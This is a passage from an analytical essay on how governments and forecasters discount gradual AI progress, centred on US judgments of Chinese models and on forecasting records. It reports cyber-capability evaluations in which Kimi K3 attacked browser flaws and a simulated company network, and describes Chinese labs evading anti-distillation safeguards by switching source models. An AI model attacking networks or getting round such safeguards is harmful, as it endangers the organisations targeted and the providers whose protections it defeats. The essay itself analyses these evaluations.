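How data is presented also affects whether people notice a slow change. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told more than 700 Americans about a fictional town where people traditionally skated on the lake in winter. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated both sets of data to have equally strong trends over time.

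People who saw the lake graph rated climate change's effect on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for the temperature group, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real data from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the experiments, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to medium.

Liu and colleagues then asked about 400 people whether they saw a point where the pattern clearly changed. About 73% of those with the lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those with the temperature graph, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. But the data contained no sudden change, and the researchers call the impression an "illusion". A yes-or-no graph helps people notice a trend partly by giving them a false impression of when it happened.

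*Informing the Boiling Frog* acknowledges that the advantage may come not only from that illusion but also from emotional connection and ease of reading. Losing a skating lake, for instance, is sadder than losing a degree of frost. Both groups also saw 80 years of data at once instead of living through those years, so the experiment is better evidence of how people read a finished record than of whether they would have noticed the change as it happened.

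A similar graph for AI might show whether any public model could finish a 40-hour task. It would show "no" for years and then "yes", even though the underlying ability had risen smoothly. The graph would get attention on the day the answer changed, and anyone who had seen only the "no" entries might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

### An alarm that never goes off

People can get used to gradual gains by following a rule that looks reasonable, even if their memory and eyesight are good. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, a time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which means it grows by about 21% each month.

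Suppose a rival's best model starts the year with a time horizon of two hours and improves smoothly. An analyst writes a monthly report and flags any change of more than 25% since the previous one.

| Month | Time horizon | Change since last report | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 hours | n/a | n/a |
| 3 | 3.6 hours | 21% | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 6.3 hours | 21% | 3.2 times |
| 9 | 11.3 hours | 21% | 5.7 times |
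| 12 | 20.2 hours | 21% | 10.1 times |

The analyst never raises a flag, although the model has progressed from a two-hour task to one that would take a skilled person two and a half working days. The rule would also miss faster growth of 25% a month, which compounds to more than a fourteenfold increase in a year.

The 25% threshold makes some sense because scores for individual models are noisy, and an analyst who flagged every 10% change would raise many false alarms. But the rule also filters out steady growth of 21% a month, which compounds over a year, while noise tends to cancel out.

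Whether the alarm goes off depends partly on how often the analyst reports. At this rate of growth, a time horizon takes about 35 days to rise by 25%. If the analyst reported every six weeks instead of every month, every report would carry a flag, even though the rival had done nothing differently.

Counting hours instead of percentages would also help, because exponential growth looks flat in percentages. In hours, each monthly gain is bigger than the one before, rising from about 25 minutes in the first month to about three and a half hours in the last.

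Real progress is also less smooth than the table shows. If the rival released one model every 3.6 months, the analyst would see several reports with no change and then a doubling, which would trip the alarm. The example fits best when several of the rival's companies release models on different dates, or when one company makes frequent small updates to a model. Even with big jumps, an analyst could get used to an alarm that went off three times a year.

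### What analysts' records can do

The evidence about weather, dots and drawings comes from members of the public and students, who mostly had no earlier records to check. Professional analysts can open last year's report and see that the time horizon was two hours, whereas people who saw Fisher's drawings one at a time couldn't look back at earlier ones.

Records help only if analysts use them to compare over long periods. Heuer quotes an official review of American intelligence's performance before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. By their own accounts, analysts had often worked from "the day's take", hastily comparing it with the previous day's material, and had not systematically considered the accumulated evidence. They had the older material, but their routine didn't require them to go back to it. This evidence comes much closer to the work of governments than any laboratory study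 does, but it relies on what analysts remembered after a failure.

Written assessments can also make it harder to change one's mind. Heuer notes that once an analyst commits to a view in writing, both the analyst and the organization have an interest in maintaining it. An old report that gives the rival's score as two hours is useful for comparison, but if its author also wrote that the rival is years behind, the author has a reason to read the next score as consistent with that view.

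Heuer suspected that following a subject from the start could be a handicap too. In a 1964 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, people watched blurred photographs of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass, slowly come into focus. Those who started with the blurriest version needed a clearer picture to recognize it than those who started with a less blurred one. If this applies to intelligence work, an official who first looks at a rival's AI programme when the evidence is good may judge it better than an analyst who has followed it from the beginning.

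In at least one case in AI forecasting, a written record worked as it should. Without a written forecast from January, Cotra could easily have felt that the 12-hour result in March was about as expected.

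## How a rival's AI progress gets discounted: US judgments of China

Cotra corrected her view by checking it against a written forecast, and the United States has begun to keep a comparable record for Chinese AI. Since 2025 a federal testing centre has published measurements of China's leading models, and politicians, officials and reporters have commented publicly on them.

Americans who play down a Chinese model usually say that its makers only copied an American one, that China is still months behind, or that the model's benchmark score doesn't reflect its real ability. Each of these objections is sometimes true, so whether one is fair depends on the evidence about the particular model.

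### What "eight months behind" means

The gap is usually summarized as a lag, the number of months after the leader that a rival reaches the same measured capability. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated China's lag at about eight months.

If both countries' best models double their time horizon every 3.6 months, the pace METR measured, an eight-month lag is about 2.22 doublings. The leader's time horizon is then always 2^2.22, or about 4.7, times as long as its rival's. When the leader's is 14 hours, the rival's is about 3 hours.

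| Month | Leader's time horizon | Rival's time horizon | Leader's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 hours | 3 hours | 4.7 times | 8 months |
| 6 | 44 hours | 9.5 hours | 4.7 times | 8 months |
| 12 | 141 hours | 30 hours | 4.7 times | 8 months |

The rival's models go from doing a morning's work to doing nearly four working days' work, a tenfold rise, while the lag stays at eight months. An official who asks each quarter whether China has caught up will therefore get the same answer every time.

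The equal growth rates are an assumption. METR's figure describes the leading public models, most of them American, and Chinese models may improve more slowly. If the length of the tasks they can do doubled every 4.5 months instead, the rival would reach 19 hours after a year and its lag would grow from 8 months to about 10.4. "China is falling further behind" would then be true, although its models could do tasks more than six times as long as those they could do a year earlier.

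The lag is the right measure of who is ahead. Duncan explains in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that the American lead in cybersecurity gives government and business time to strengthen their defences before similar hacking tools spread. An eight-month lag gives them that long to prepare.

The lag between American and Chinese models is the wrong measure when the danger starts at a fixed level of ability. A company with a weakly defended network is at risk once an attacker's model is good enough to get in, however much better American models are by then. In such cases, the lag is useful mainly for estimating when Chinese models will reach that level. If American models reached it in March, an eight-month lag means Chinese models would reach it in November.

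### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

After Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts put the US lead over China in AI at three years or more (Chow, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost less than similar American ones. The release upended stock markets around the world, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), and people began to measure the lead in months.

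The alarm had some basis. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, tracks the gap between the two countries' best models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 when R1 came out, and about 9 by November 2025. SCSP estimated these values by eye from a chart, but the swings are large enough to matter. People who concluded in January 2025 that China had caught up were relying on an unusually narrow gap, which had widened enough by November to make it just as easy to dismiss the scare.

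In September 2025 CAISI published its first comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, and it solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

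Lutnick's description fits those results, but it leaves out how fast DeepSeek was advancing. CAISI had also tested R1, then eight months old. R1 solved 25% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and V3.1 solved 55%. On a set of hacking challenges, the score rose from 17% to 40%. CAISI also noted in its announcement that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

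In September 2025, CAISI listed cost among the ways DeepSeek lagged, because one American model did similar work for 35% less on average. By May 2026, DeepSeek's newest model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, so the finding on cost was out of date, although DeepSeek still lagged in performance.

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It judged the model the best Chinese one so far, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1 and still behind the best US models. CAISI added that more Chinese companies were now working at their country's frontier, which comparing only the two countries' best models can't show.

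For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, it turned the comparison into a number of months. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, it can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks. CAISI fitted it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and plotted each model's capability against its release date. A Chinese model's lag is how much earlier the line for American models reached the same capability. V4 performed about as well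 as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI also rated capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The eight-month figure averages skills in which China had nearly caught up with others in which it was much further behind. In mathematics, V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests, though those tests may have been too easy to separate models that both scored 96% or more. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%, and on hacking challenges it scored 32% to 71%.

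### When a benchmark score deserves a discount

DeepSeek's own figures for V4 suggested a lag of about two months, not eight. It reported results on benchmarks where V4 roughly matched the best American models from February and March. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. One was PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the scores were 74% and 81%.

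The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI's reports give this record:

| Report | Chinese model | CAISI's judgment | Its score on SWE-Bench Verified | Best American score in the report |
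|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind on almost every benchmark | 55% | 67% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement, still behind | 56% | 67% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | 74% | 81% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model from six months earlier | 75% | 90% |

CAISI may have changed its test conditions between reports, so small differences mean little. The Chinese score still rose by 20 points in ten months, while the American score rose by 23. Every verdict in that period was some version of "behind", which was correct because the American score had risen more.

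On PortBench, a test that no developer had seen, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4. Someone who said in July that the gains on the public test were not real therefore had good evidence.

The discount is unfair when people apply it to only one side. American developers can train on public benchmarks too, so an official who dismisses V4's 74% should also doubt GPT-5.5's 81%. A model can also be worse than its scores suggest without being weak. After all the corrections, CAISI still found V4 about as capable as the model OpenAI was selling as its best eight months earlier.

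Testers disagree about which way the gap is moving. CAISI's chart suggests that it is widening, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes, while the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, shows it roughly steady. Britain's AI Security Institute found it narrowing, at least in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and V4 performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

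The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the department whose secretary had announced that American AI dominates, but it published its method and committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, which is a real safeguard against bias. The choice of tests may explain more than politics does. Chinese models do worst on CAISI's private tests, and the British figures cover only hacking.

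Some of the disagreement may also come from whether the gap is measured in points or months. Suppose that both countries' models gain 20 points a month and China trails by eight months, or 160 points. If the American models speed up to 40 points a month and the Chinese models do the same eight months later, the gap grows to 320 points, though China still trails by eight months.

Estimates of the gap vary widely even for a single model. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in CAISI's overall score and about four months behind in its hacking score, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February. Artificial Analysis placed it alongside GPT-5.5. An official could cite a respectable source for almost any gap from zero to six months.

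### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, it was among the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites that people see.

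The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Until then, it reported, American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Chow wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks, which surprised many in Washington. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

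A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a less dramatic picture. One test asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, whereas the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the worst outcome for a victim, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

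The testers also ran K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven.

The Axios headline was wrong about hacking, and people who had taken comfort in an American lead of six to 12 months were closer to the truth. Both judgments were still based on K3's distance from the American models. UK AISI and CAISI also concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it a way in. An attacker who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with one success in ten. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a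 real attack would be harder.

Comparisons between AI models can quickly go out of date. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, and by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models. K3 had not got any worse, but someone who watched only its rank would have thought that Moonshot was slipping.

### How much copying explains

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is standard and legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. One example in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the review, comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong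 University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

Such projects are small next to the campaigns that American companies allege. By SCSP's count, Anthropic had attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies by June 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody has verified them independently.

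People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" China's progress, and pointed to innovations that Chinese laboratories have published and American researchers recognize. SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, concedes that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from what it gained by copying.

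If Chinese models had improved mainly by copying American ones, they should be weakest where the American models refuse to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains K3's poor hacking scores this way. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set of Claude's answers would contain few answers to them. The testers had switched those filters off on the American models, so they measured skills that outsiders could hardly have copied.

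GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation so well. Anthropic has accused Z.ai of distillation too, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in hacking than it was overall. The volume of alleged copying is also a poor guide to quality. In SCSP's figures, DeepSeek accounts for about 150,000 exchanges and Alibaba for 28.8 million, but DeepSeek made the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by May. DeepSeek may also have copied from other companies, or some of its copying may have gone undetected.

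Cutting off access is a better test, because a company that depends on copying should then slow down. Something like this happened in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot responded by copying from other American companies. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, but they are good reason to think distillation matters a lot.

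"They only copied it" is a reasonable point about what a rival will do next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities that China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States, including through distillation and chip smuggling. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies deliberately slowed down. A rival that relies mostly on American outputs would slow down too, while one with strong research of its own would catch up.

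The remark is misleading about what a model can do now. K3 can break into the simulated network regardless of what it learned from, and once Moonshot has published its weights, no American safeguard can remove that skill. People who say "only" here are discounting an ability because they know where it came from, much as Turing and Brooks described people discounting a machine once they understood how it worked.

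### Where "nine months" came from

In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) wrote in the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months versus competitors". A reader who remembered CAISI's May figure of eight months might have concluded that the gap had grown slightly.

According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that they trailed the best American models by roughly three to six months. They thought the lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. Chinese companies haven't lost all access, as Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta shows.

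The nine-month estimate can't be compared directly with CAISI's eight months because it comes from a different evaluator. DeepSeek's researchers have tended to rate their models more favorably than CAISI does. In the spring, DeepSeek's figures put V4 about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. If DeepSeek's researchers think the current lag is up to six months, CAISI might well find a longer one.

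The estimate is more interesting as a judgment of how much copying helps, made by people who should know. By that estimate, DeepSeek would fall three to six months further behind without distillation. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its models' time horizons would then be 1.8 to 3.2 times shorter. That is a substantial loss, but DeepSeek's lag would still be well under the three years that experts described in 2022.

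Limits on computing power may set China back more than the loss of distillation. Since November 19, Chinese companies have needed an American licence to use large clusters of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which had been a way around the export controls. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects to put out a major release every year or more instead of every six months. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be delayed until early 2027 or later. Z.ai is less exposed to the restriction than Moonshot because it has partly switched on a data centre with Chinese chips.

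If these delays happen, "still months behind" will be a fair summary and may understate the gap. But six months passed between CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap and the newspapers' figure of nine months. If Chinese models kept METR's pace in that time, they became about three times more capable, which a reader could not tell from comparing the two headlines.

### What Washington expected

American intelligence agencies have treated China as a serious competitor in AI, which counts against the view that Washington dismissed Chinese progress. Their 2026 annual threat assessment, published in March, calls China "the most capable competitor" of the United States in AI. It also says that other powers' "robust progress" is challenging American economic and security advantages, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). AI takes up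 far more of the 2026 assessment than of the 2024 or 2025 editions, but the 2025 edition had already described a Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

Three months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, citing officials, that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". President Trump had told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot." Both statements could be true, since a large lead can still be shrinking. The agencies could also have ranked China correctly in March and still misjudged how fast it was advancing. An error about speed matters most for the argument that discounting leads to strategic surprise.

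The Axios report is thin evidence that the agencies made such an error. It doesn't give their earlier forecasts, so outsiders can't check how far off they were. Its evidence for Japan is a product from Sakana that switches between publicly available models, including American ones, and Sakana's own claim that it can match Anthropic's strongest system. That shows how hard it is to keep a capability in one country, but it is weak evidence that Japan can build frontier models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought it quite possible that China had very good models it had not released, and called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans must have the best. Public benchmarks can't settle this. American companies also have unreleased models, so the true lag could be shorter or longer than the lag between released ones.

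Officials who took comfort in the lead had reasons that don't depend on benchmarks, since a country can have a model close to the frontier but lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it. Chan told the committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all.

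Chan also doubts that the two governments have the same goal. He says Beijing wants AI that is cheap to run and widely used in factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than AGI. Chinese open-weight models have already overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. CAISI's eight-month figure doesn't measure running costs, adoption or downloads.

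## The argument from normalization to strategic surprise

Americans who discounted a particular Chinese model were often right. A government could still make a series of sensible discounts and miss a rival's overall progress until it was too late. That would be a strategic surprise, a state's failure to grasp a major threat in time to respond, even when evidence of it was available. The argument that AI could lead to one has six premises:

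1. A rival's gains arrive in steps, none of which is alarming alone.
2. Warning depends on indicators, which are observable events that analysts name in advance and agree to treat as signs of a larger development.
3. People explain indicators away once a rival has met them.
4. Intelligence analysts and policymakers share this habit.
5. At some level, the rival's accumulated capability is decisive.
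6. The discount lasts until the rival reaches that level.

If all six premises are true, the state will recognize the danger only when the rival can already override its defences or deterrence. The conclusion needs every premise, so small doubts add up. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%. The premises about explaining indicators away, about officials and about how long the discount lasts all concern the same habit, so they would tend to be true or false together, and the combined probability should be somewhat higher. But even 26% would be a high probability for an outcome this bad.

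### Steps that cause no lasting alarm

The first premise fits the way AI has improved, in steady gains that a constant lag can hide.

Some steps have caused alarm, though. DeepSeek's R1 upset stock markets in January 2025, and Kimi K3 led to headlines that America's lead was gone. Both alarms weakened when later results showed a wider gap. The argument still holds if no step causes lasting alarm, and the Chinese record supports that better than the stronger claim that no step causes any alarm.

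A rival's abilities could also jump. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in February, draws on interviews with senior national security figures. It contrasts AI that improves gradually as developers put more resources into it with AI that improves abruptly, and leaves open which picture is right. If progress is abrupt, a rival could surprise even a state that never discounts AI advances, because no smaller steps would have come first.

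### Whether warning depends on indicators

The second premise is too strong as stated. Governments also learn about rivals from spies, intercepted messages and accidents, and people have sometimes acted on a danger without an agreed signal, as they did with ozone-depleting chemicals. But naming an event in advance can still help a great deal.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocking many Americans. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that President Eisenhower was less surprised. The CIA had already published two National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, with assessments of when the Soviets could orbit a satellite. Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster recalled him saying that a launch was "not anything I haven't been worrying about for three years or more".

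Eisenhower cared about Sputnik mainly as evidence that the Soviets could build long-range missiles. He had thought about that possibility for years, so nobody had to persuade him that the satellite mattered. This account comes from a CIA journal and relies on an aide's memory, so it may flatter both the agency and the president.

A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but AI offers less to see, so indicators may matter more for AI than for missiles. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries possible inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe very little. They think this could erode the traditional indicators and create new ones.

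If a rival hid its best model completely, there would be no results to explain away. The state would still be surprised, but secrecy would be the cause, and better habits of judgment wouldn't prevent it.

### Explaining an indicator away

There is no well-documented public case in which a government named an indicator for a rival's AI, saw the rival meet it and then dropped the indicator. CAISI measures Chinese models, but its reports don't state in advance what score should change American policy. The evidence for the third premise therefore comes mainly from experiments on the public and arguments among AI researchers and commentators. In Santoro and Monin's experiments, people who read about AI gave more weight to what machines lacked, but they didn't stop valuing the abilities machines had.

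Explaining a result away is also often correct. For example, CAISI's private test did not support Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2's coding ability. The argument works only if officials explain away good evidence, and nobody knows how often they do that.

A state could also fail to respond without explaining away the evidence. Pruet and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about AI may have created "a period of false stability". If scientists can't say whether AI will soon undermine existing defences, expensive preparations seem premature. An official can then accept that a rival has met an indicator, agree that this is serious, and still decide to wait. One interviewee told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap."

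This kind of inaction is closer to normalization than to moving the goalposts, and it needs a different remedy. Writing a threshold down makes it harder to deny later that a rival has crossed it, but doesn't make anyone act.

### The forecasting record

Intelligence agencies publish few forecasts of AI progress, so the best public evidence about how well careful judges predict it comes from forecasting contests. The contestants most like intelligence analysts are superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

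Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives four of the forecasts that proved too low:

| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast | Result |
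|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd's own | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd's own | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

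Todd had been more optimistic than most people about FrontierMath but still forecast about a third of the actual score. Todd also did not expect models to reach 97% until 2030.

Ignoring company leaders' predictions would have been a mistake in this period, though an understandable one given their obvious interest in exaggerating. A biased source can still be informative if its bias is small and consistent enough to correct for. According to Todd, someone who took a leader's prediction for the next six months and expected it to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

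An earlier contest gave a similar result. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

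If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, since faster general progress in language models would raise every score. It makes more sense to treat the forecasting errors as one large misjudgment about the pace of AI than as four pieces of bad luck.

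### Why low forecasts don't prove the AI effect

A forecast is about what machines will be able to do, whereas the AI effect is about how people judge an ability once a machine has it. A forecaster who expected 32% on FrontierMath might regard 94% as a great intellectual achievement, while another who forecast 94% exactly might think that solving such problems takes no intelligence. To find the AI effect, one would have to ask forecasters what a score would mean, then ask them again after a model had reached it.

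Todd offers less dramatic reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, so Todd often forecast something in between. Todd also thought too much in percentage points. On a steady exponential trend, a score that rises from 2% to 4% should later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says the later forecasts were more accurate.

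Another of Todd's mistakes is closer to the habit at issue here. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027, partly because the ability to solve hard problems with known answers, which FrontierMath tests, might not carry over to finding new ideas. That doubt was reasonable, like many of the doubts about Chinese benchmark scores, but it turned out to be wrong.

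Expecting little change also works well for most subjects. In the 2022 contest, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Superforecasters who had learned to distrust predictions of rapid change had good reason to do so, but this habit made their forecasts about AI less accurate.

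The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than was actually removed. Since the forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated these technologies, their errors don't show a general reluctance to admit progress. The errors could reflect a reluctance specific to AI, or the ordinary difficulty of predicting any technology.

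Some AI forecasts were also accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is also the benchmark in the survey most directly relevant to security.

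AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that AI had improved at about 65% of the pace it depicted, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

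The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the fourth premise. Skilled people with no stake in the companies tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters did so in both contests. The record doesn't show that they explained the results away afterwards.

### What national security officials think

The forecasters were mainly predicting what leading American models would do, and few of them had to advise governments about rivals. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from closer to government, in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The respondents were nearly unanimous that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress and adapts slowly.

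The choice of participants limits how directly this supports the fourth premise. IST sent 350 invitations, mostly through its own professional networks, and added people other participants suggested. The 111 people who took part were offered an honorarium of $150. All were based in the United States, and 87% were serving or had served in the US government. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

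The respondents work on AI policy and agreed to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, so they probably take AI more seriously than their colleagues do. Only 16% of them named intelligence as an area of expertise. The sample is therefore a poor guide to what the typical analyst believes, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a convenience sample.

The finding comes from optional written answers, in which respondents were asked about the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, a wording that presupposes there is one. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one person wrote. Another said that colleagues "think they have time to act, react, and plan". These respondents were describing other people, and their own forecasts weren't complacent, since 63% expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032, and 80%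 by 2035.

The survey is still useful as testimony from insiders. Many respondents had sat in the relevant meetings, and nearly a quarter of those with government experience had served for 20 years or more. They described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before. This suggests news of AI progress spreads slowly through government, which is a simpler explanation than the AI effect. Their accounts are also consistent with Heuer's description of analysts who fit new information into an old picture.

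Some respondents thought the community made both errors. One said leaders overestimate what AI can do now or soon, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. If that is right, an American official could overestimate a Chinese model's abilities in the laboratory and underestimate how quickly Chinese forces would learn to use it, or the reverse.

IST also asked whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI with human-level abilities in every field. Of the respondents, 39% were confident that they would and 39% were sceptical. A warning might not be enough, since respondents said that no process existed for turning a sign of lost control over AI into a decision. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write in the foreword that the community had largely reached the right verdict but had not acted on it.

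IST stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face within a week. Some respondents might describe their colleagues differently after these events.

### Whether any capability would be decisive

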